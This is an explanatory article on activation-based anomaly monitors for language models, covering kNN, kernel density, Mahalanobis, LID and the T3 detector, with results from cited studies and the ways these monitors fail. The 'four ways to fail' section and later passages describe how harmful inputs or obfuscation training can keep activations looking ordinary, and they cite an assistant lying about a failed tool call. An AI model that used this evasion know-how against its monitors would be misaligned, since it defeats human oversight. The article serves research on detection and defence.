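# Can density and nearest-neighbour activation monitors be evaded or broken by distribution shift?

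## How a monitor compares activations with known examples

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. A reference-set monitor stores the activations a network produced on examples known or assumed to be acceptable (the reference set) and raises an alarm when a new case produces activations unlike them. Its main attraction is that building it requires no examples of harm, since these aren't available for harms that nobody has foreseen.

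The idea comes from outlier detection in statistics. From 2017 on, researchers applied it to image classifiers to detect unfamiliar kinds of images and adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to make a model or its monitor err. Later work applied it to large language models, where the targets include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety training), lies about the use of software tools, and backdoors (behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present). Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe the general problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. A defender has a trained model and a set of trusted examples on which it behaves normally, and must decide whether a new output came from the same internal processing or from some other mechanism.

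Every monitor in this family relies on the assumption that harmful cases produce unusual activations and harmless ones do not. This assumption can fail under distribution shift, when the cases a monitor is used on differ from those it was fitted on. It can also fail if a person or training process pushes the activations from harmful cases closer to ordinary ones.

### From a conversation to a single number

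Suppose a monitor checks a conversation with a language model. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long. A model with 40 layers reading 1,000 tokens produces 40,000 such vectors. To reduce the conversation $x$ to one vector $z$, the monitor's builder picks a layer and either a token position or some average over positions. The same reduction is applied to each reference example to get $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The monitor then computes a score $S(x)$ from the relation between $z$ and these stored vectors, and flags the conversation if $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

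How much a distance score helps can depend on which token's activations it uses. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, added a distance score to a guard model, which is a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations, and tested the pair on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data. The guard model alone caught 38.8% of the harmful conversations on average. With distances computed from its activations at the last token, the pair caught 44.8%. Most of that gain disappeared when the Feng team instead averaged the activations over all tokens (39.3%) or took the largest value of each number over all tokens (40.6%). Activations from the same network before its training as a guard gave between 39.3% and 40.0%, whatever the position. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last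 token works best because the guard model was trained to give its safe-or-unsafe verdict there, and because a token's activations in models of this type depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's can reflect the whole conversation.

A monitor's performance also depends on which layers it uses. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that earlier layers of an image classifier often separated abnormal pictures better than the last one, and combined the layers' scores in a weighted sum. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor defence for language models, ranks the layers and keeps only the most informative. With both procedures, it is hard to tell which layers are informative without some abnormal cases to test them on. Lee and colleagues set their weights with a logistic regression on validation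 samples, which had to include both normal and abnormal cases.

The choice of layer can greatly affect detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. Their monitors had to pick out the Bob cases. On modular arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, the detection score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.867 over single layers. It reached 0.964 when they combined the layers and 1.000 at layer 10, though nobody could have known beforehand to use that layer.

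The monitor flags activations that differ too much from those in its reference set. Johnston and colleagues built theirs from easy Alice questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with twelve other names. A good monitor would therefore have to treat a hard question from an unfamiliar Alice as normal and flag a hard question from a Bob, even though its reference set contained neither kind of question. Feng and colleagues used the safe conversations from their training data as their reference set.

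The threshold, by contrast, needs only harmless cases. One fixes a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and chooses $t_\alpha$ so that

$$\Pr_{x \sim \text{safe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big) = \alpha .$$

Feng and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 1% and used 2,160 safe conversations to choose the threshold. About 22 of those conversations lie above the threshold, and its position depends on those few. The equation gives no guarantee for safe conversations from a different distribution.

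### Probes and guard models

Two other kinds of monitor, probes and guard models, look similar from outside. A probe is a small classifier that also reads activations, but it learns from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless cases. A guard model usually uses its own language model to read the text of the conversation. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes with 12.6 million parameters on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect harmful prompts. On three collections of such prompts, the probes reached F1 scores (which combine the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct) of 99%, 83% and 84%, competitive with guard models more than a thousand times their size.

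Probes and guard models estimate whether a case resembles known harmful examples more than known harmless ones, while a reference-set monitor estimates only whether it resembles the stored examples. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with training data in which every software call succeeds and is labelled "safe". During later use, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A guard model that has learned the rule "software calls are safe" will let the lie through. A distance score can catch it because the reference set contains no failed calls, but the score would also rise if the assistant had honestly reported the failure.

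The families are less distinct in practice than in theory. The distance score that worked best for Feng and colleagues used a guard model's activations. The reference set held only safe conversations, but the guard model had been trained with harm labels, and this training shaped the space in which they measured distance.

### Scores from neighbours: kNN distance and kernel density

The most direct score is the distance to the nearest stored examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every activation vector by its own length, sort the reference vectors by their distance from the new one, $z^*$, and take the distance to the $k$-th in the list:

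$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2 .$$

This k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score does not require the reference activations to have a particular shape, so they may bend or fall into many separate clumps. It works only if straight-line distance tracks the differences one cares about and out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, those drawn from a different distribution than the reference set, lie relatively far from that set. Sun and colleagues report that the raw neighbour distance in a standard classifier did not perform well, and that a compact feature space with normalised lengths was the key to making it work. However, normalisation scales every vector to length 1, so the score cannot detect activations that are abnormally large but point in a familiar direction.

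The designer must also choose $k$. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With $k = 1$, one bad example in the reference set makes everything near it look acceptable. With $k = 200$, a new case of a legitimate but rare kind that has only 150 stored examples looks remote, even if it exactly matches one of them.

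A kernel density estimate lets every reference example count, with a weight that falls off with distance. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, computed it from the last hidden layer of an image classifier. If the network assigns picture $x$ to class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training pictures of that class, then

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

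where $\phi$ stands for the activations. A low value is suspicious. The bandwidth $\sigma$ settles what counts as near: an example at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at $3\sigma$ about 0.0001. If $\sigma$ is too small the estimate is all spikes and gaps, and acceptable cases fall into the gaps. If it is too large it smooths over gaps that are real. The formula assumes that a single bandwidth suits crowded and thinly populated regions alike, and this version assumes a predicted class, which an image classifier supplies and an open-ended conversation does not. Feinman and colleagues expected it to catch an adversarial picture lying far from the training pictures of its predicted class, and to struggle with one lying very near them.

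### The Mahalanobis distance

Keeping every example is unnecessary if a summary will do. Lee and colleagues summarise the reference set by the mean of each class, $\hat\mu_c$, and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, which records how much the activations vary in each direction around their class mean:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \big(f(x_i) - \hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i) - \hat\mu_c\big)^{\!\top} .$$

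Here $f(x_i)$ are the activations of reference example $i$, $y_i$ is its class and $N$ is the number of examples. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = \min_c \, \big(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\big)^{\!\top}\, \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\big) .$$

The inverse matrix divides the deviation in each direction by how much the reference set varies in that direction. Suppose a two-dimensional reference set is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The point (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4/2 = 2. The point (0, 0.5) is eight times nearer to the centre in straight-line distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0.5/0.1 = 5, because reference examples almost never lie half a unit out along the second axis, while they sometimes lie 4 units out along the first.

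The score treats the activations of each class as Gaussian, with the same covariance (spread and tilt) for every class. The negative logarithm of the probability density is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the farthest cases are the least probable. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption with the known result that if the activations of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take the same form as those of a standard classifier's output layer. But a classifier with that output layer may have activations that are not Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be.

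Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on learned activations, and every class failed. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attributed much of the poor Gaussian fit to large differences in vector length. They found that dividing each vector by its length consistently improved detection across 44 image models. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) offers a modest defence of the Gaussian, on the grounds that it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions, and that it is unclear what would fit better.

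Language models usually have no classes. Feng and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to all safe conversations, and Johnston and colleagues fit one per layer.

### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

With two dimensions and a thousand examples, the covariance is easy to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries. A thousand examples can show variation in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance in the remaining 3,097 is exactly zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance cannot be computed without one. With somewhat more examples than dimensions, the matrix has an inverse, but the estimate still understates the variance in the directions where the examples vary least. A harmless new case that moves a little along one of those directions therefore gets an enormous distance.

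Shrinkage mixes the raw estimate $S$ with a perfectly round cloud of the same average variance:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho)\, S + \rho\, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{D}\, I ,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, $\operatorname{tr}(S)/D$ the average variance over them, and $I$ the identity matrix. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes the mixing weight $\rho$ from the data. *CLASP* (2026), a detector of unfamiliar images, uses this formula with a small extra constant on the diagonal for numerical stability. The benefit is largest when examples are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested user requests with a 768-by-768 matrix. Shrinkage beat the raw estimate on every dataset when there were five examples per class, and the raw estimate became competitive once 1,500 examples were available.

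Shrinkage also changes what the monitor is sensitive to. In the two-dimensional example, the variances are 4 and 0.01, with an average of 2.005. A shrinkage weight of 0.1 changes them to about 3.8 and 0.21. The point (4, 0) still has a distance of about 2.1, but the distance of (0, 0.5) falls from 5 to about 1.1, so it now looks more ordinary than (4, 0). This removes a false alarm if the second axis had low variance only because the sample was small, but it hides an anomaly if the low variance was real. Shrinkage also doesn't fix every problem with the distance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines cases in which the informative signal lies in directions where the reference set varies a lot, so scaling by variance reduces the signal's influence.

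The alternative is to drop directions. Johnston and colleagues had fewer examples than dimensions, and for one of their scores they projected the activations onto the directions in which the reference set varied at all. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for estimating language models' uncertainty, describes a variant that reduces the dimensions before fitting the covariance. This makes the calculation possible, but the monitor can't detect a case that differs from the reference set only along a dropped direction.

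### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Even with a perfectly estimated covariance, the squared distance can miss an anomaly in a single direction when there are many dimensions. It is a sum of $D$ terms, one per direction, and each term averages 1 for an ordinary case from a Gaussian. In 4,096 dimensions, ordinary cases therefore score around 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A case five standard deviations out in one direction would stand out clearly in the two-dimensional example, but here it adds only about 25 to the score, well within the normal variation.

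Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a real network. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar pictures, the two differed clearly in the 120 directions of greatest variance and hardly at all in the others, and the others contributed enough to the sum to drown the difference. The proposed repair subtracts a second distance, $\mathrm{MD}_0$, measured from a Gaussian fitted to the whole training set with the class labels ignored:

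$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \min_k \big\{ \mathrm{MD}_k(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x) \big\} ,$$

where $\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the squared distance to class $k$. This amounts to a likelihood ratio: how much better does the best class explain the activations than a general background does? In directions where class and background have nearly the same spread, the two terms cancel. On the CIFAR pair the chance of ranking an unfamiliar picture above a familiar one rose from 0.75 to 0.81. In an artificial example with one telling dimension among many uninformative ones, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

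The subtraction assumes that the background fit captures what is common to all cases and irrelevant to the question. If a case is equally unusual for the class and for the background, that unusualness adds little to its score. If the reference set has no classes, every case scores zero, because the two Gaussians are the same. For language models, *LM-Polygraph* therefore describes a version whose background comes from a large general-purpose text collection. Subtracting the background distance does not always help. Ren and colleagues found that most of the advantage disappeared once they had fine-tuned the network on the reference task, except on the DNA-sequence data. Johnston and colleagues dropped a simplified version after it did worse than the plain distance in early trials.

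### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The remaining score is about how neighbours are spaced, whatever their distance. Let $F(r)$ be the share of examples within distance $r$ of a point. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at that point is the limit of $r F'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. If the examples nearby lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles their number and the LID is 1. On a flat sheet doubling the distance quadruples it, and the LID is 2. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the maximum-likelihood estimate from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

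$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1} .$$

Suppose a case has its four nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ratios of these distances to the last are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, their logarithms average −0.592, and the LID estimate is about 1.7. Another case has neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, so the logarithms average −0.080 and the estimate is about 12.5. A kNN score with $k = 4$ is 4 for both. The LID estimates differ because the first case's neighbours are spread evenly from 1 to 4, whereas the second has no neighbours closer than 3.4. Ma and colleagues give a similar example with fifty neighbours, in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same mean neighbour distance and the same kernel density but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

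Ma and colleagues expect adversarial pictures to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because natural pictures lie on a surface with relatively few dimensions, and an alteration can move a picture off it in any of the thousands of directions that pixels allow. The LID estimate assumes that the $k$ nearest neighbours are close enough to reveal the local structure and that their distances follow a power law there. It uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change it. Their detector is partly a probe rather than a pure reference-set monitor, because they computed the LID at every layer and trained a classifier on those values with labelled adversarial, noisy and normal pictures.

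The choice of formula may matter less than the discussion above suggests. Johnston and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around its neighbours. The performance of the two scores correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. When Feng and colleagues raised the tolerated false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 2%, average recall rose from 33.7% to 44.1% for their guard model alone, and it rose from 34.9% to 56.3% for the guard model with a Mahalanobis score.

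To avoid picking a threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve of recall plotted against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it averages recall over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no operator would accept. If the scores of harmless and harmful cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 0.90 to about 30%. Recall can be even lower with other score distributions. If a tenth of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the rest score lower than every harmful case, the AUROC is still 0.90, but any threshold that flags just 1% of harmless cases misses all the harmful ones.

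A monitor can have a higher AUROC than another and still miss more unfamiliar inputs at a fixed false-alarm rate. Sun and colleagues used pictures of textures as the unfamiliar inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The kNN score had an AUROC of 0.950, against 0.929 for the Mahalanobis distance, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed 26.7% of the textures, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 23.2%.

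Low false-alarm rates matter because harm is usually rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. A monitor with 50% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate catches 50 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms.

### Four ways to fail

A reference-set monitor can go wrong in four ways, with different causes and remedies. First, harmful cases may look ordinary by chance, because the activations at the chosen layer do not reflect the difference. One cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same activations because its training did not push it to separate them. Feng and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own guard models, whose activations for many of the misbehaving conversations were close to those for familiar ones.

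Harmless cases may look unusual, for example when users write in a new language or bring a new kind of task. Feng and colleagues test for this with safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Builders can lower the threshold to catch more harmful cases or raise it to flag fewer harmless ones, but to do both, they need better activations or a better reference set.

The other failures come from how inputs are selected. An attacker may search for harmful inputs that keep the activations close to the reference set. The model itself doesn't change, so the attack depends on how many such inputs exist. Jailbreaks written without any monitor in mind are a poor test of this attack, because they weren't chosen using the monitor's score.

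Finally, a model may have been trained so that its activations look ordinary even when it behaves harmfully. Keenan and colleagues cite such deliberate obfuscation as their reason for looking for a signal outside the activations. This obfuscation requires control over training, which a supplier of tampered models has but an outside user lacks. A developer could also cause the same problem unintentionally by penalising the model during training whenever a monitor raises an alarm.

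## The case for flagging whatever differs from known examples

The case for reference-set monitors starts from a weakness of probes and guard models, which can be trained to catch a harm only after somebody has thought of it. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, say this favours attackers, because an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the training examples left out, while the defender must keep adding examples. They argue that safety comes "not from enumerating what is harmful, but from deeply understanding what is ...". Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, add that a fixed set of harmful examples can lack whole kinds of bad behaviour, or subject areas new to the model, as well as new jailbreaks.

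Examples of acceptable use are easier to collect than examples of misuse. Public collections hold tens of thousands of ordinary requests to chatbots, and Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector reaches an AUROC of about 0.9 with only 1,000 of them. The proposal is therefore to learn what acceptable use looks like and flag everything else.

The argument also has a statistical form. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of acceptable cases and $q(x)$ that of harmful ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a defender who knew both would get the highest recall at any given false-alarm rate by flagging a case whenever $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds a threshold. A defender with no examples of harm doesn't know $q$. If harmful cases were equally likely to turn up anywhere, $q$ would be constant, and the best rule would be to flag a case whenever $p(x)$ is small. The argument therefore works without examples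 of harm, but it assumes that harmful cases are not concentrated where acceptable ones are common.

### Early results on image classifiers

The approach first succeeded on pictures. Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and tested each network on pictures from other collections. They mainly compared the Mahalanobis score with ODIN, a method based on the classifier's confidence. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-100 received pictures of rooms and buildings from the LSUN collection. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, the Mahalanobis score caught 90.9% of the LSUN pictures and ODIN caught 45.6%.

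With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, the plain distance at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.939, below ODIN's 0.967. It reached 0.991 only after Lee and colleagues combined the layers and made a small adjustment to each picture before scoring it. They tuned both additions on 1,000 familiar pictures and 1,000 pictures from the collection the monitor then had to detect. When they tuned on adversarial pictures instead, the monitor's recall for a CIFAR-100 network fell from 90.9% to 56.6% on LSUN and from 91.9% to 41.9% on SVHN. Recall fell much less for networks trained on SVHN.

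In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested a CIFAR-100 network's Mahalanobis detector on LSUN. Its AUROC was 0.982 when they tuned it on LSUN itself, but 0.434, worse than guessing, when they tuned it on house numbers. The reference set held only familiar pictures in both cases, so the drop came from tuning that did not carry over to LSUN.

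Ma and colleagues tested their LID detector on adversarial images from five standard attacks. Against the strongest attack, its AUROC was 99.2% on handwritten digits, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. A detector that combined kernel density with a measure of the network's uncertainty had 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7%. But both detectors had been trained on labelled examples of the same attack. When Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the simplest attack alone and tested them on the strongest, LID's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 93.3% and that of kernel density by itself was 91.2%, so LID lost most of its lead.

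Lee and colleagues later tested the LID detector on a different network trained on CIFAR-10, against an attack by the designers of Ma's strongest attack. The LID detector scored 82.2%, and the Mahalanobis detector scored 95.8%. When tuned only on a simpler attack, the Mahalanobis detector still scored 93.9%. On an attack called DeepFool, the same change in tuning lowered its score from 91.6% to 78.1%.

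These experiments gave good reason to think that familiar pictures occupy a recognisable region of activation space and that many abnormal ones fall outside it. They are weaker evidence about security, because the attacks were designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the detector. However, Ma and colleagues reported that their detector withstood an attack they aimed at it.

### Which directions carry the signal

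Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the score works so well when its main assumption, that every class has the same spread and tilt, is implausible for a standard classifier. Such a network separates classes mainly by the angle of the activation vector, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction.

To find out, they split the distance into parts. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the principal components of the reference set, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the reference activations vary along them:

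$$\Delta^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} .$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the case lies from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference set along that direction. Computing the sum over a subset of directions shows how well that subset detects unfamiliar pictures. Kamoi and Kobayashi did this for a CIFAR-10 network with 512 activations in its last hidden layer, using SVHN for the unfamiliar pictures. They also measured how well a simple classifier could predict the class of a CIFAR-10 picture from the same directions.

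| Directions used | AUROC for unfamiliar pictures | Accuracy at naming the class |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 | 94.1% |
| The 9 with the most variance | 0.881 | 94.1% |
| The other 503 | 0.941 | 20.5% |

The nine directions of greatest variance account for about 70% of the variance and are enough to identify a picture's class. The other 503 identify the class little better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time, yet they detect unfamiliar pictures slightly better than all 512 directions do. A single Gaussian fitted to all the pictures, ignoring their classes, also had an AUROC of 0.939, so detection didn't need the class structure either.

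Dividing by $\lambda_i$ explains this, because it magnifies small disturbances along the minor directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that unfamiliar images also vary more than familiar ones along these directions. Euclidean distance gives such disturbances almost no weight, and its AUROC was only 0.893.

Shrinkage raises the variance estimates of the low-variance directions, so it can suppress the signal there along with the noise. But for the two more similar collections that Ren and colleagues compared, the difference lay among the directions of greatest variance.

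In this network, the score depended mostly on activity that had little effect on the answer. A high score therefore showed that the picture was unlike the training pictures, not that the network was handling it wrongly. This doesn't matter if the goal is to detect unfamiliar pictures, but someone who wants to detect harmful behaviour needs a further reason to think that it is associated with unfamiliar inputs.

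### A filter built from a language model's own activations

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried the idea on language models. They distinguish between filtering requests with an approved-list, which lets an assistant answer only a certain range of requests, and with a block-list, which rejects known kinds of bad ones. Out-of-distribution detection offered a way to build something like an approved-list without writing it out. Their reference set was requests from people who wanted help. The monitor had to use activations from a chosen layer of the model to separate new requests of that kind from ones that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

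The score was a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance for data without classes. Bai and colleagues computed one distance with the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and another with $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$, which keeps the variance of each activation but ignores how activations vary together, and subtracted:

$$S(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu) .$$

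The difference is large when the individual values are ordinary but their combination is not. Take two activations with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A case at (1, −1) has a full distance of 20 and a diagonal distance of 2, which gives a score of 18. A case at (3, 3) has a full distance of about 9.5 and a diagonal distance of 18, which gives a score of −8.5. Ordinary cases average 0, so the second case looks safer than an ordinary one even though it is three standard deviations out on both activations.

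Detection improved with model size, and in large models the middle layers worked best. The best AUROC, from a model with 52 billion parameters, was about 0.85. When Bai and colleagues gave the detector ten examples of harmful requests, its AUROC rose to 0.94. With the same help, a model of 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the 4,000-times-larger model without the examples. Bai and colleagues accept that the purely reference-based filter is clearly worse at this particular task, but they point out that it isn't tied to the harmful content they had and could also keep a coding assistant from answering questions unrelated to code.

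Chen and colleagues offer a more recent version. Because high-dimensional activations are hard to model from safe examples alone, they first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a small number of active features from a very large set. In some of their models, 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Safe examples that lie near one another share most of their active features. The simpler of their two detectors clusters the safe examples and scores a new case by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only the features most often active in safe text.

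Across six language models, this detector's AUROC ranged from 0.762 to 0.937. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.756 to 0.914 and outperformed the new detector on one of the largest models, Gemma 4 26B (0.901 against 0.856). A linear probe trained on labelled harm scored between 0.972 and 0.993. As in Bai's experiment, a little unsafe data helped a great deal, and Chen and colleagues describe performance as near-optimal once they used 1% of the unsafe data for calibration.

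The gap between these detectors and the probe doesn't refute the case for reference sets, because the probe had labelled examples, which a defender wouldn't have for the next kind of harm. A fair comparison would use harms that are new to both monitors, as the benchmark of Feng and colleagues does.

### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly and colleagues make the most ambitious claims for the approach. Their system, T3, passes each prompt through three separate text-embedding models instead of using the activations of the model it protects. Embedding models are networks trained to turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The main reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from public collections of requests to assistants.

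T3 scales every vector to length 1 and computes four features from each embedding model. Each of the $m$ reference prompts is the centre of a ball just large enough to reach that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The new prompt is the centre of another ball, which reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the batch under test.

| Feature | Value for a new prompt |
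|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by $km$ |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the new prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

The feature called recall is unrelated to a monitor's recall. The three embedding models together give twelve numbers per prompt, and T3 fits a density model to these numbers using only safe prompts. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The other uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data. T3 gives a high score to a prompt whose numbers are improbable under the model.

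The second stage lets T3 also flag a prompt that lies inside unusually many reference balls, whereas a kNN or Mahalanobis score flags only remote prompts. Ganguly and colleagues motivate this with the typical set, a concept from information theory. For a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions with variance 1 in each, nearly all samples lie between 30 and 34 units from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but practically no sample falls there, so a point 20 units out is highly abnormal even though it is closer to the mean than any real example.

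The recall and coverage features depend on what else is in the batch. If a batch holds several hundred similar harmful prompts, each one's nearest neighbours are other harmful prompts, so its ball is small and contains few or no safe reference prompts. If one of those prompts arrived alone amid ordinary traffic, its neighbours in the batch would be harmless and its ball would be larger, so it could look much more normal. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without these two features. On four benchmarks, its AUROC fell from at least 0.997 to between 0.949 and 0.967, and the error rate they report rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. These weaker results may be a better guide to how T3 would perform on a service where harmful prompts are rare.

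Ganguly and colleagues define that error rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their published figures seem to be the share of harmful prompts missed when it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the rate is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, it is 22.17%, or 133 out of 600. This is still a useful measure, but on this reading a 2% rate does not mean that only 2% of harmless users would get a false alarm.

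### What the English-language tests measured

On six collections of toxic and hateful English text, the support-vector version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. Its error rate on one of them, the Davidson collection, was 3.5%. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 61.7% for the guard model DuoGuard, but other systems in the same test came closer to T3. The guard model PolyGuard had an error rate of 22.2%, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, had one of 10.7%. T3 did better on prompts that violate policies in specialised fields, with AUROCs of 0.995 or more for computer code and for human resources, and it also performed well in other languages.

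In most of these tests, however, the harmful text came from the benchmark and the safe text from Ganguly and colleagues' collection of requests to assistants. A detector can therefore score well by distinguishing hateful social-media posts from chatbot instructions, even if it does not detect the hate. Similarly, a prompt about a company's hiring practices differs from general-purpose requests in topic as well as harmfulness. Guard models classify by harm, so these other differences do not help them.

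In two tests, both classes of text came from the same dataset. The first used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. T3 did well, with an AUROC of 0.934 against DuoGuard's 0.931, but Ganguly and colleagues had replaced the usual reference set with 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The second used hh-rlhf, which contains pairs of assistant responses and records which one people preferred. No method tested, including T3, was significantly better than guessing at separating the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

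Ganguly and colleagues attribute that failure to the data, since even the preferred half contains toxic material such as lists of profanities. They conclude that T3 works only if the reference set represents safe use. Yet their appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of four sources of the safe prompts used in the main tests. Even researchers who argue for careful curation included such a source, so sampling acceptable use is harder than they suggest.

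T3 uses separate embedding models, so its results are only indirect evidence about activation monitors. They bear on whether harmful prompts are unusual as texts. A model's activations reflect its prompt, so what is true of the text may often be true of the activations. But activations also depend on how the model processes the text, which T3 does not measure. A backdoor, for example, could change that processing while the model's prompts and answers still read normally. One advantage of using separate embedding models is that they would not change if the protected model were trained to keep its own activations ordinary. For the same reason, T3's successes are no evidence that an activation monitor would survive such training.

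### Must a harmful request be unusual?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that harmful prompts should stand out because an adversarial prompt must depart from the patterns of natural language to exploit a weakness the model picked up in training. This is plausible for jailbreaks that rely on strings of odd characters or an elaborate fictional frame, since they get past the model's safety training by being strange.

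Many harmful requests need no such work. A nurse and a poisoner can ask in the same words which medicines are dangerous together. A request for a friendly message urging customers to ring a number today could come from a dental practice or a fraudster. Someone looking for a former partner in hiding may ask for help tracing an old friend. In each case the harm comes from the asker's purpose, which the wording need not reveal. Even when the purpose is plain, the phrasing may be standard, since "write a letter that" is a common opening for letters of any kind. These requests lie where $p(x)$ is high, and the statistical argument fails for them because $q(x)$ is high there too.

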